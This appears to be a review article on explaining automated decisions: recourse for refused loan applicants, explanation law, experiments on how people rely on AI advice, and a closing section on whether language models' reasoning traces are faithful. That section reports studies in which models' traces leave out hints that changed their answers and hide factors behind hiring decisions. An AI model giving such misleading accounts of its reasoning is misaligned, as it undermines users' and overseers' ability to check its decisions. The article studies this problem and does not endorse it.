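These results seem to conflict with those of Cheon and colleagues, who found that lists of important features were usually useless. The task probably explains the difference. The employer's model simply added up weighted skills, students could improve any skill, and another star never counted against them. A list of important skills was therefore also a list of skills worth improving. This is often not true for refused borrowers, because some of the features on their list cannot be changed, or changing them would make no difference.

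The participants were also not people who had been refused, and the researchers deliberately created the clash with the timetable. The researchers argue that such clashes are common in real life because no model has information on everything that matters to a person. If so, a lender should give exact figures for more than one route and say which other changes would count in the applicant's favour.

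### Advice that pleases the model

An applicant can follow a counterfactual explanation, get the loan and still be no more likely to repay it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* distinguishes acceptance, where the model's prediction changes, from improvement, where the outcome it predicts changes, in this case whether the person will repay. The paper argues that recourse should achieve both.

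Following an explanation's advice can change a decision without making the applicant more likely to repay, if the model relies on a sign of reliability that does not cause it. Suppose a lender's model approves people who pay their bills by direct debit because they usually repay their loans. Organised people tend to choose direct debit, but setting one up doesn't make anyone organised. A refused applicant who follows the advice to set one up gets a loan they may be unable to afford, and the debt could leave them worse off than the refusal did.

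Advice can stop working if many people follow it. Suppose the lender approves any group in which at least 80% of past borrowers repaid. Of 100 borrowers with direct debits, 90 repaid. Another 100 people then set up direct debits on the lender's advice and get loans, but only 50 of them repay. The lender retrains its model on all 200 borrowers, of whom 140, or 70%, repaid. The new model refuses people with direct debits, including anyone who has just set one up because an earlier letter advised it.

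*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect, in which people who follow advice change the data, and the advice stops working once the model is retrained. Of the three kinds of recourse it compares, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid in this way. Causal recourse takes account of how an applicant's actions affect their other features, but it can still recommend changing a feature that has no effect on repayment. The third kind, advice aimed at improvement, remained valid in a wide range of settings because people who followed it did become better borrowers.

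Improvement-focused advice requires more of the lender, which needs to know what makes people repay as well as what predicts that they will. The advice may also be harder to follow than advice to set up a direct debit. But according to Upadhyay and colleagues, institutions resist explaining their models partly because they fear that applicants will "game the system". Improvement-focused advice removes this reason for secrecy, because a lender has little to fear from applicants who become more able to repay.

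An applicant who becomes more creditworthy can still be refused if the model changes. Lenders also replace models because the economy changes or they want to take less risk. Someone who needs three years to save $60,000 may find that the lender has raised its threshold to $80,000. In its refusal letter, the lender could promise to honour its advice until a given date. Without such a promise, the applicant has to guess whether a counterfactual explanation, which describes the model used for the refusal, will still apply.

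### Contesting the decision

Some applicants don't need to change anything, because the lender made a mistake or treated them unfairly. They need different information than applicants looking for recourse do, and the rules that keep useless advice out of a letter can remove it. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues describe a model that would approve someone if their income were $10,000 higher, or if it were only $1,000 higher and their gender were different. The second counterfactual is useless as advice but strong evidence of discrimination. The researchers want engineers to look for such cases, but a refused applicant could also use them in a complaint.

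Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested which explanations help people notice mistakes. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 adults imagined being the applicant in five credit decisions and chose whether to accept or challenge each one. Two of the decisions were correct. In another, the algorithm had used false data, which showed a debt collection account the applicant did not have. In the other two, the data were right but the algorithm's reasoning was poor. One refusal was based only on a debt collection account, despite an income of £180,000, and the other did not factor in an income of £280,000.

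Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants. Another showed only the features the algorithm used, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt. The other two combined these, one with the exact rule behind the decision and one without it. The table gives approximate percentages of participants.

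| | All data available | Features used | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the false data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Telling people more about the algorithm made them more confident but worse at recognising poor reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Alternatively, the extra information may have made the errors harder to spot. The simple list also included data that the algorithm had ignored, such as the high income, which may have prompted people to object.

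The experiment did not include a group without any explanation, so it cannot show how much the simple list helped. The researchers used their own simplified model of missed payments to decide which refusals counted as wrong. Participants did not have to write a complaint or argue with a bank. Still, the results suggest that an applicant who wants to contest a decision should see the data the lender held about them as well as the features that counted most.

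### What the law requires

For about half a century, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American creditors to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The Act does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and the letter, called an adverse action notice, does not have to explain how the applicant could get approved.

Cheon and colleagues want clearer rules that would make explanations support recourse. They also suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from applicants who have no route to approval and notify developers or regulators instead. That would keep applicants from acting on useless advice, but it would take away the reasons they need to contest the decision. A better letter would give the reasons and tell applicants that nothing they can change would alter the result under the current model.

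The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), explained what this phrase means. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

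According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The legal website datenrecht.ch notes in its summary that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to recommending counterfactual explanations, but the court did not require them. Its stated purpose was to let people understand and challenge a decision, which is different from showing them how to get a better one.

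The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes such information from the right of access.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, and the decision seriously affects a person. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. As with the American notices, a lender could probably meet this requirement without telling the applicant what to change.

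Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems and changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so anyone relying on either right should check the current text and dates.

Even with all these rights, an applicant gets a single explanation and has no way to test it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations as a public good, with an intermediary between consumers and the companies that score consumers. An intermediary with thousands of explanations could compare applicants who differ mainly in age to see whether a lender treats older people differently, which an applicant cannot tell from one explanation.

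## Explanations for people deciding whether to follow a model's advice

The doctor needs an explanation of a risk score to decide whether to follow it, which is a different purpose from the refused loan applicant's.

### Counting the disagreements

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Someone who avoids both shows appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten compared only people's final decisions with the advice. This method is flawed because people and models often make the same mistake independently. If a doctor already believes that a patient has pneumonia and the model wrongly agrees, the misdiagnosis counts as overreliance even though the advice didn't change the doctor's mind.

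Another ten experiments used a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers count only the cases in which the person's first answer or the model's advice was right, but not both.

| Person's first answer | Model's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly switched |
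| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept their answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

This gives two measures:

**relative AI reliance = right switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right**

**relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong**

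A doctor who always follows the model accepts 100% of its right advice and rejects 0% of its wrong advice. For a doctor who never follows it, the figures are 0% and 100%. A doctor who switches to the model's answer in a random 70% of disagreements can expect 70% and 30%. The two figures add up to 100% each time because none of these doctors can tell right advice from wrong. A total reliably above 100% means that the person can tell them apart, at least to some extent.

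### More trust and the same number of mistakes

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 100 patients, choosing between two possible diseases. They agree on 60 patients and are right about 50 of them. They disagree on the other 40, and each is right about 20. The table compares what happens when the doctor gets no explanation, an explanation that makes the model more convincing, or an explanation that helps the doctor spot the model's errors.

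| | No explanation | Convincing explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches when the model is right | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Doctor keeps their answer when the model is wrong | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Final diagnoses that match the model's | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 70 | 70 | 82 |

The convincing explanation makes the doctor trust the model more and follow it more often, but the number of correct diagnoses stays at 70. The explanation that exposes errors adds 12 correct diagnoses, although the doctor follows the model no more often.

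Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of an explanation. If the model had been right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, the convincing explanation would have raised the number of correct diagnoses from 70 to 76, even though the doctor would still have been unable to tell good advice from bad. Following the model every time would have led to even more correct diagnoses.

Much of the research has measured trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Even a much stronger correlation would not show whether people's trust was warranted.

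### Explanations in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

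Who was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, so people would have done better to accept every AI answer. For identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. If so, people who need advice because they don't know the subject will tend to be worse at judging when to trust it.

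The experiments in the meta-analysis differed in many other ways, and their results varied widely, so an average near zero could still include some explanations that help and others that do harm. Studies that compare explanations within one experiment are more informative on this point.

One of these, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), used the two reliance measures. People who saw examples correctly switched to the AI's answer more often than people who saw only a list of features. But they were less likely to keep their own answer when it was right than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges from about 1% or less to 25% or more. The pattern resembles that of the convincing explanation in the table, where the doctor does better on one measure and worse on the other.

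In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split up its advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations made people slightly more willing to follow advice in general, which raises average appropriate reliance if most of the advice is right.

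Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often recruited online for tasks unrelated to their work. A doctor deciding whether to follow a model's advice would know more about the task and have more to lose.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Some clinical studies cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct, so participants could accept it unread without making a mistake.

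The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial that measured the effect of a model's advice separately from the effect of its explanation. In the trial, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with the model's predictions. Adding heat maps to explain the predictions raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

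The largest of these clinical experiments also tested bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's advice. For three of those six, the advice came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

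One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, had asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. The biased model was a good test of that idea because its heat maps revealed the fault.

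| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the participants' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. With the biased model, heat maps recovered about two of the eleven percentage points lost, which could be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to know that the coloured areas were the ones the model relied on, and realise that bones can show a patient's age but not pneumonia. A clinician might also have assumed that the model had found something in the bones that people cannot see.

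*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested the effect of gradually adding detail to a model's advice. Twenty-eight clinicians involved in breast cancer care diagnosed ultrasound images, first alone and then with four versions of a model that was right 81% of the time. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the next added probabilities, and the last two also marked the suspected tumour. The simpler of those last two raised reported stress by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and none of the added detail significantly reduced mental effort. When the model's confidence was below 90%, clinicians sensibly trusted it less and took longer. High confidence raised trust by only 0.1 points, which was not significant, although the paper's summary calls the increase substantial. Everyone saw the versions in the same order,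 so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

Researchers have proposed several accounts of why explanations often fail and when they might work. In 2023 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. A completed sudoku is an extreme case of an answer that is easy to verify, since anyone can check in a minute what might take an hour to solve. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, summarises an economic argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that overreliance can be a strategic choice by people who have weighed the effort of engaging with an explanation against the likely benefit.

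An explanation can save its user time if it makes errors quick to spot. Suppose a model is wrong one time in ten, and the user loses 20 minutes to each mistake they accept. Accepting every answer then takes an average of 2 minutes per task. Doing every task without the model takes 5 minutes, so accepting every answer unchecked is faster. Now suppose an explanation lets the user spot any error in 1 minute. Checking every answer takes 1 minute, plus 5 minutes to redo the task one time in ten, for an average of 1.5 minutes, so checking is now the best choice. But if an explanation takes a minute to read and doesn't help the user spot errors, reading it raises the average from 2 minutes to 3, and a busy person is right to ignore it.

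Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, made it easier for people to check a model's predictions by changing which examples they saw. Their 98 participants judged whether a model had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script meant to be unfamiliar to them. Each digit appeared beside three examples of the model's predicted digit. The model had misidentified half of the 36 digits.

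One group saw the examples that the network treated as most similar to the digit. This is the usual method, but it can hide errors. If the network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 7, the most similar 7s are likely to be badly written too, which makes the mistake look reasonable. The other group saw three typical examples of the predicted digit, and a misread 4 looks out of place beside typical 7s. To find these examples, the software identified the parts of the image that matter most for each digit, then chose examples close to an average version of the digit in those parts.

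Participants who saw typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly, compared with 65% in the other group. They also took less time, 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They were more suspicious of wrong readings but just as confident about right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Their trust in the system did not change significantly. The experiment compared two kinds of example but had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind is better than no explanation.

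This account also explains some of the clinical failures. A heat map of a lung shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to work out whether the shadow there is pneumonia, which was the original task. The failure with the biased model is harder to explain this way, because its heat maps did show the fault, though only people with the skill to interpret them could see it.

If people skip checks because they have little to gain, higher stakes should make them more careful. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence for this, but Johnson (2026) found the opposite in *Raising the Stakes*. In that study, 52 people diagnosed invented creatures made of blocks from images described as X-rays, with advice that was right for 28 of the 40 images. Some participants could lose a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the others could lose £1.50 and read that it was mild.

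People with more at stake took longer but followed wrong advice more often. Their median relative AI reliance was 67% and their median relative self-reliance 33%, compared with 61% and 42% in the other group. Both pairs add up to about 100%, so the typical participant in either group could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Johnson gave participants no explanations, and suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the model under pressure. People with more at stake have more reason to check the advice, but they also need a way to check it.

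### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another account blames the order of events. Once people have seen an answer, they tend to stay close to it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making people think before they can accept the advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list four designs:

- People see the advice only if they ask for it.
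- People give their own answer first and can then change it.
- People wait 30 seconds before the advice appears.
- People see an explanation but no recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind in 2021. According to Kornowicz, people using them relied less on wrong advice than people who saw a recommendation and its explanation together, but they performed no better overall, so they must have lost about as much elsewhere as they gained by avoiding the model's errors. In a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who received an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more about the subject.

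Cognitive forcing may make experts rely too little on a model's advice. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who formed their own view of an X-ray first went from overreliance to underreliance. They were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

People also take longer to decide with these designs, trust the system less, feel less confident and find the AI less practical than people who get the advice immediately. A hospital that asked its staff which design they preferred might therefore choose the one that leads to more overreliance. Forcing makes the most sense where a wrong recommendation could do serious harm and the user knows enough to form a useful first opinion.

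Cognitive forcing also makes the evidence on reliance harder to interpret. To calculate the two standard measures, researchers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, which is one of the four forcing designs. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a procedure with more than one step. In ordinary use, a risk score often appears immediately, so overreliance may be worse in practice than in these experiments.

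### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Miller, whose earlier review covered how people explain things to one another, proposed a more radical change called evaluative AI. The system helps the person narrow down the options, then gives evidence for and against whichever ones they want to consider, without recommending any. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what supports that diagnosis, what counts against it and how heart failure compares. Miller argues that people naturally decide by comparing possibilities, whereas a recommendation makes them spend their effort judging the machine.

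Le and colleagues built a version for estimating whether a house had a low, medium or high price. It measures evidence with a formula:

**weight of evidence = log(how common the feature is if the option is true ÷ how common it is if the option is false)**

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, but only 20% of other houses do. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, which is the fireplace's weight, is positive, so a fireplace counts in favour of a high price. If a third of all houses have a high price, the odds of a high price are 1 to 2 before we know about the fireplace. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. A feature that is less common in high-priced houses has a negative weight.

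One group saw the weights for all three prices but no recommendation. A second saw a recommendation and the weights behind it, and a third saw only those weights. The first group made more accurate estimates than the other two. It overrelied on the model less than the second group, but was slightly less likely to benefit when the model was right.

Kornowicz's next test was less successful. The 375 participants, all recruited in Germany, saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The score for each estimate was the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not), so lower scores were better. Saying 80% about someone who did earn more scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

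| What participants saw | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| A recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| A recommendation with evidence for and against | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative design, in the last row, had the worst average score, although the differences between the scores could be chance. The differences in time were clearer, as people using it took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people with no help or only a recommendation. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round, and they usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other.

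Several things could explain the two experiments' conflicting results. Le and colleagues displayed evidence on six features automatically, while Kornowicz's participants had to click for evidence on twenty. Kornowicz's model was also not much better than the participants, so they had little to learn from it. And its evidence came from SHAP scores, which do not directly measure how much a fact should change someone's estimate.

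Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked whether recommendations change the kind of mistakes people make. Imagine two investigators who each check 100 files, half of which contain a match for a suspect. One misses 15 matches and reports 5 false ones, while the other misses 5 and reports 15 false ones. Both are right 80 times, but the second investigator accuses three times as many innocent people. A measure called the criterion captures how much evidence a person requires before saying yes:

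**criterion = −½ × [Z(share of real matches found) + Z(share of non-matches reported as matches)]**

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, where 50% is 0, 90% is about 1.28 and 10% is about −1.28. The cautious investigator's criterion is 0.38 and the other's is −0.38.

In one experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but a recommendation lowered people's criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Compared with that of people working alone, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds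 per set, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criterion was no more stable.

A lower standard of evidence is sometimes better. Participants without help were very cautious, so a lower standard would have helped them find themes they were missing. A doctor screening for a treatable cancer may prefer some false alarms to a missed tumour, while a forensic analyst should prefer some misses to a false alarm. But a recommendation can shift this balance without the user noticing. For the analyst, avoiding that shift may be worth an extra 20 seconds per case, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

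### Using the same model for months

Participants made four estimates in Kornowicz's study and judged 20 sets of words in Benk and Miller's, but a doctor may use the same model for years. People may become too sceptical of a model if they see it make mistakes early on, or stop checking it if they find it reliable. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, already required less evidence in the second half than in the first.

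Few trials can measure how repeated use of algorithmic advice changes people's decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of such advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. In many trials, the same doctor receives advice for some patients but not for others. If the advice also changes how the doctor treats the other patients, comparing the two groups gives a wrong estimate of the advice's effect.

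Wang and Baiocchi propose that some doctors get the tool at different times, others lose it at different times, some have it throughout and some never have it. Comparing long-term users with first-time users on the same day would show whether people become more or less careful with use. Comparing doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show whether using it had improved or weakened their own judgement.

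## Explanations that a language model writes for its own answers

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually gets reasons along with the answer. The model writes these reasons in the same way that it writes the answer, whereas SHAP scores and heat maps come from separate software that measures or tests the model.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Many language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the trace can affect the answer. Companies often show users a summary in place of the trace. A justification gives reasons to support an answer that already exists, so it cannot have affected that answer. The same model or a different one can write it.

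For the question about medicines, the trace might be several pages long. In it, the model might confuse one drug with another, correct the mistake and note that the user seems to be hoping for a yes. The summary might be two lines about checking for interactions, and the justification might be a tidy paragraph on how the liver breaks down each drug.

Companies differ in whether they show users a model's full reasoning trace or only a summary. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in March 2026 DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed full traces to ordinary users, while Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4's trace to programmers and showed everyone else a summary. OpenAI and Google also seem to show summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Summaries spare users a lot of reading and keep sensitive parts of the trace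 private, but a user who sees only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

### Why convincing text may not be faithful

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, judges explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether they help people do what they are trying to do). Readers can judge plausibility just by reading, but not faithfulness, because they can't see the computation behind the answer.

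A language model first learns from a huge amount of human writing what a plausible reason looks like, and it can produce one for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Developers then train it further to give responses that people prefer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots explain their answers by default because people like longer responses. Neither stage of training normally compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

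Readers can misjudge which text describes how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed people answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 and asked whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants found R1's own reasoning trace helpful in 56.5% of cases. When the text was a justification that a different model had written after R1 had finished, they found it helpful in 83% of cases.

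Even a full reasoning trace can omit factors that affected the answer, because a model can do some of its reasoning in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) without writing it down. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on activations in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and different explanations when asked the same question twice. A single explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually decides.

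### How often the stated reasons match the real ones

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a testable definition of faithfulness, which compares how much a fact in a question affects a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mention that fact. Researchers measure the effect by changing the fact, keeping everything else the same and recording how much the answers change. Suppose changing an applicant's age alters a model's loan decision in 40% of cases, while changing their savings alters it in 5%. If the explanations mention savings 90% of the time and age 2% of the time, they are unfaithful, even if they look sensible.

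In one common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

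Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a developer trained a model affected this rate more than the model's size did. The average rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion.

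These rates are approximate. When Young judged the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little. The tests also cover only influences that researchers planted, so a trace that mentions a hint may still omit something else that affected the answer.

People who see only the final answer learn less than those who see the trace. In Young's data, about 87.5% of traces contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6% of the visible answers did. These are keyword counts, so they include traces that mention a hint without stating that it influenced the answer. But the gap is so wide that a user who never opens the trace will probably miss many influences that are stated there.

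There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information about how they behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanations helped a second model predict the first one's behaviour. This held for every model tested, though even for the best ones the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

The missing information matters most when the model makes a decision about someone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had models act as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions staff, and searched for factors that changed their decisions without appearing in their reasoning. It found such factors in the hiring decisions. A rejected candidate who received the model's written reasons would not see these factors, and so would not know there was anything to contest.

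The person asking about medicines, by contrast, wants to know whether the medicines are safe, not how the model reached its answer. They need an explanation that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as support for an answer, whether or not it describes the model's own process. For example, a correct paragraph about how the liver handles the two drugs is useful if the person can confirm it with a pharmacist, even if the model never used that information.

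### Answers that readers cannot check

Palod and colleagues tested this with people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The five groups had 25 people each. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

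One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's trace, a summary of it, a justification, or a text with arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers report each group's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and its recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

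**wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision**

For the group that saw only the answers, this is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%.

| What participants saw | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and justification | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
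| Answer and full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

People made the same number of correct judgements whether they saw the full trace or the two-sided text. Those who saw the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while those who saw the two-sided text accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

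The study is too small to establish that. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between two groups. The gap between the two-sided text and the answer alone is 6 points, and the gap with the justification is 11. The evidence is a little stronger that traces and justifications made people accept more right answers, since those gaps are 14 or 15 points. A safer conclusion is that none of these texts made people good at the task, since even the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

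Arguments on both sides may also make people less accurate on problems they already know how to solve. For the problems that participants said they already knew how to solve, 80% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 61.5% with the two-sided text. These figures come from few judgements, but a person who knows the answer could plausibly lose confidence after reading a well-written argument against it.

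Like evaluative AI, the two-sided text offers evidence for and against each option, but the person still sees the model's answer. It is also easy to produce, because the same model can write both sides. A larger trial would therefore be worthwhile.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on justifications alone. Their 320 participants read facts about 20 people and predicted either whether each person's income was above a threshold or whether each student would pass a course. All saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a justification in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

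The justifications had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw a neutral justification followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive justifications had less effect, perhaps because participants found the language unconvincing, but they made people slower to decide. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

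The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had an effect similar to that of the convincing explanation described earlier. They raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they did not raise the share of wrong advice that people overrode.

### Arguments that readers can follow

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question gives a short argument and asks what follows from it or what is wrong with it. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly.

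| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

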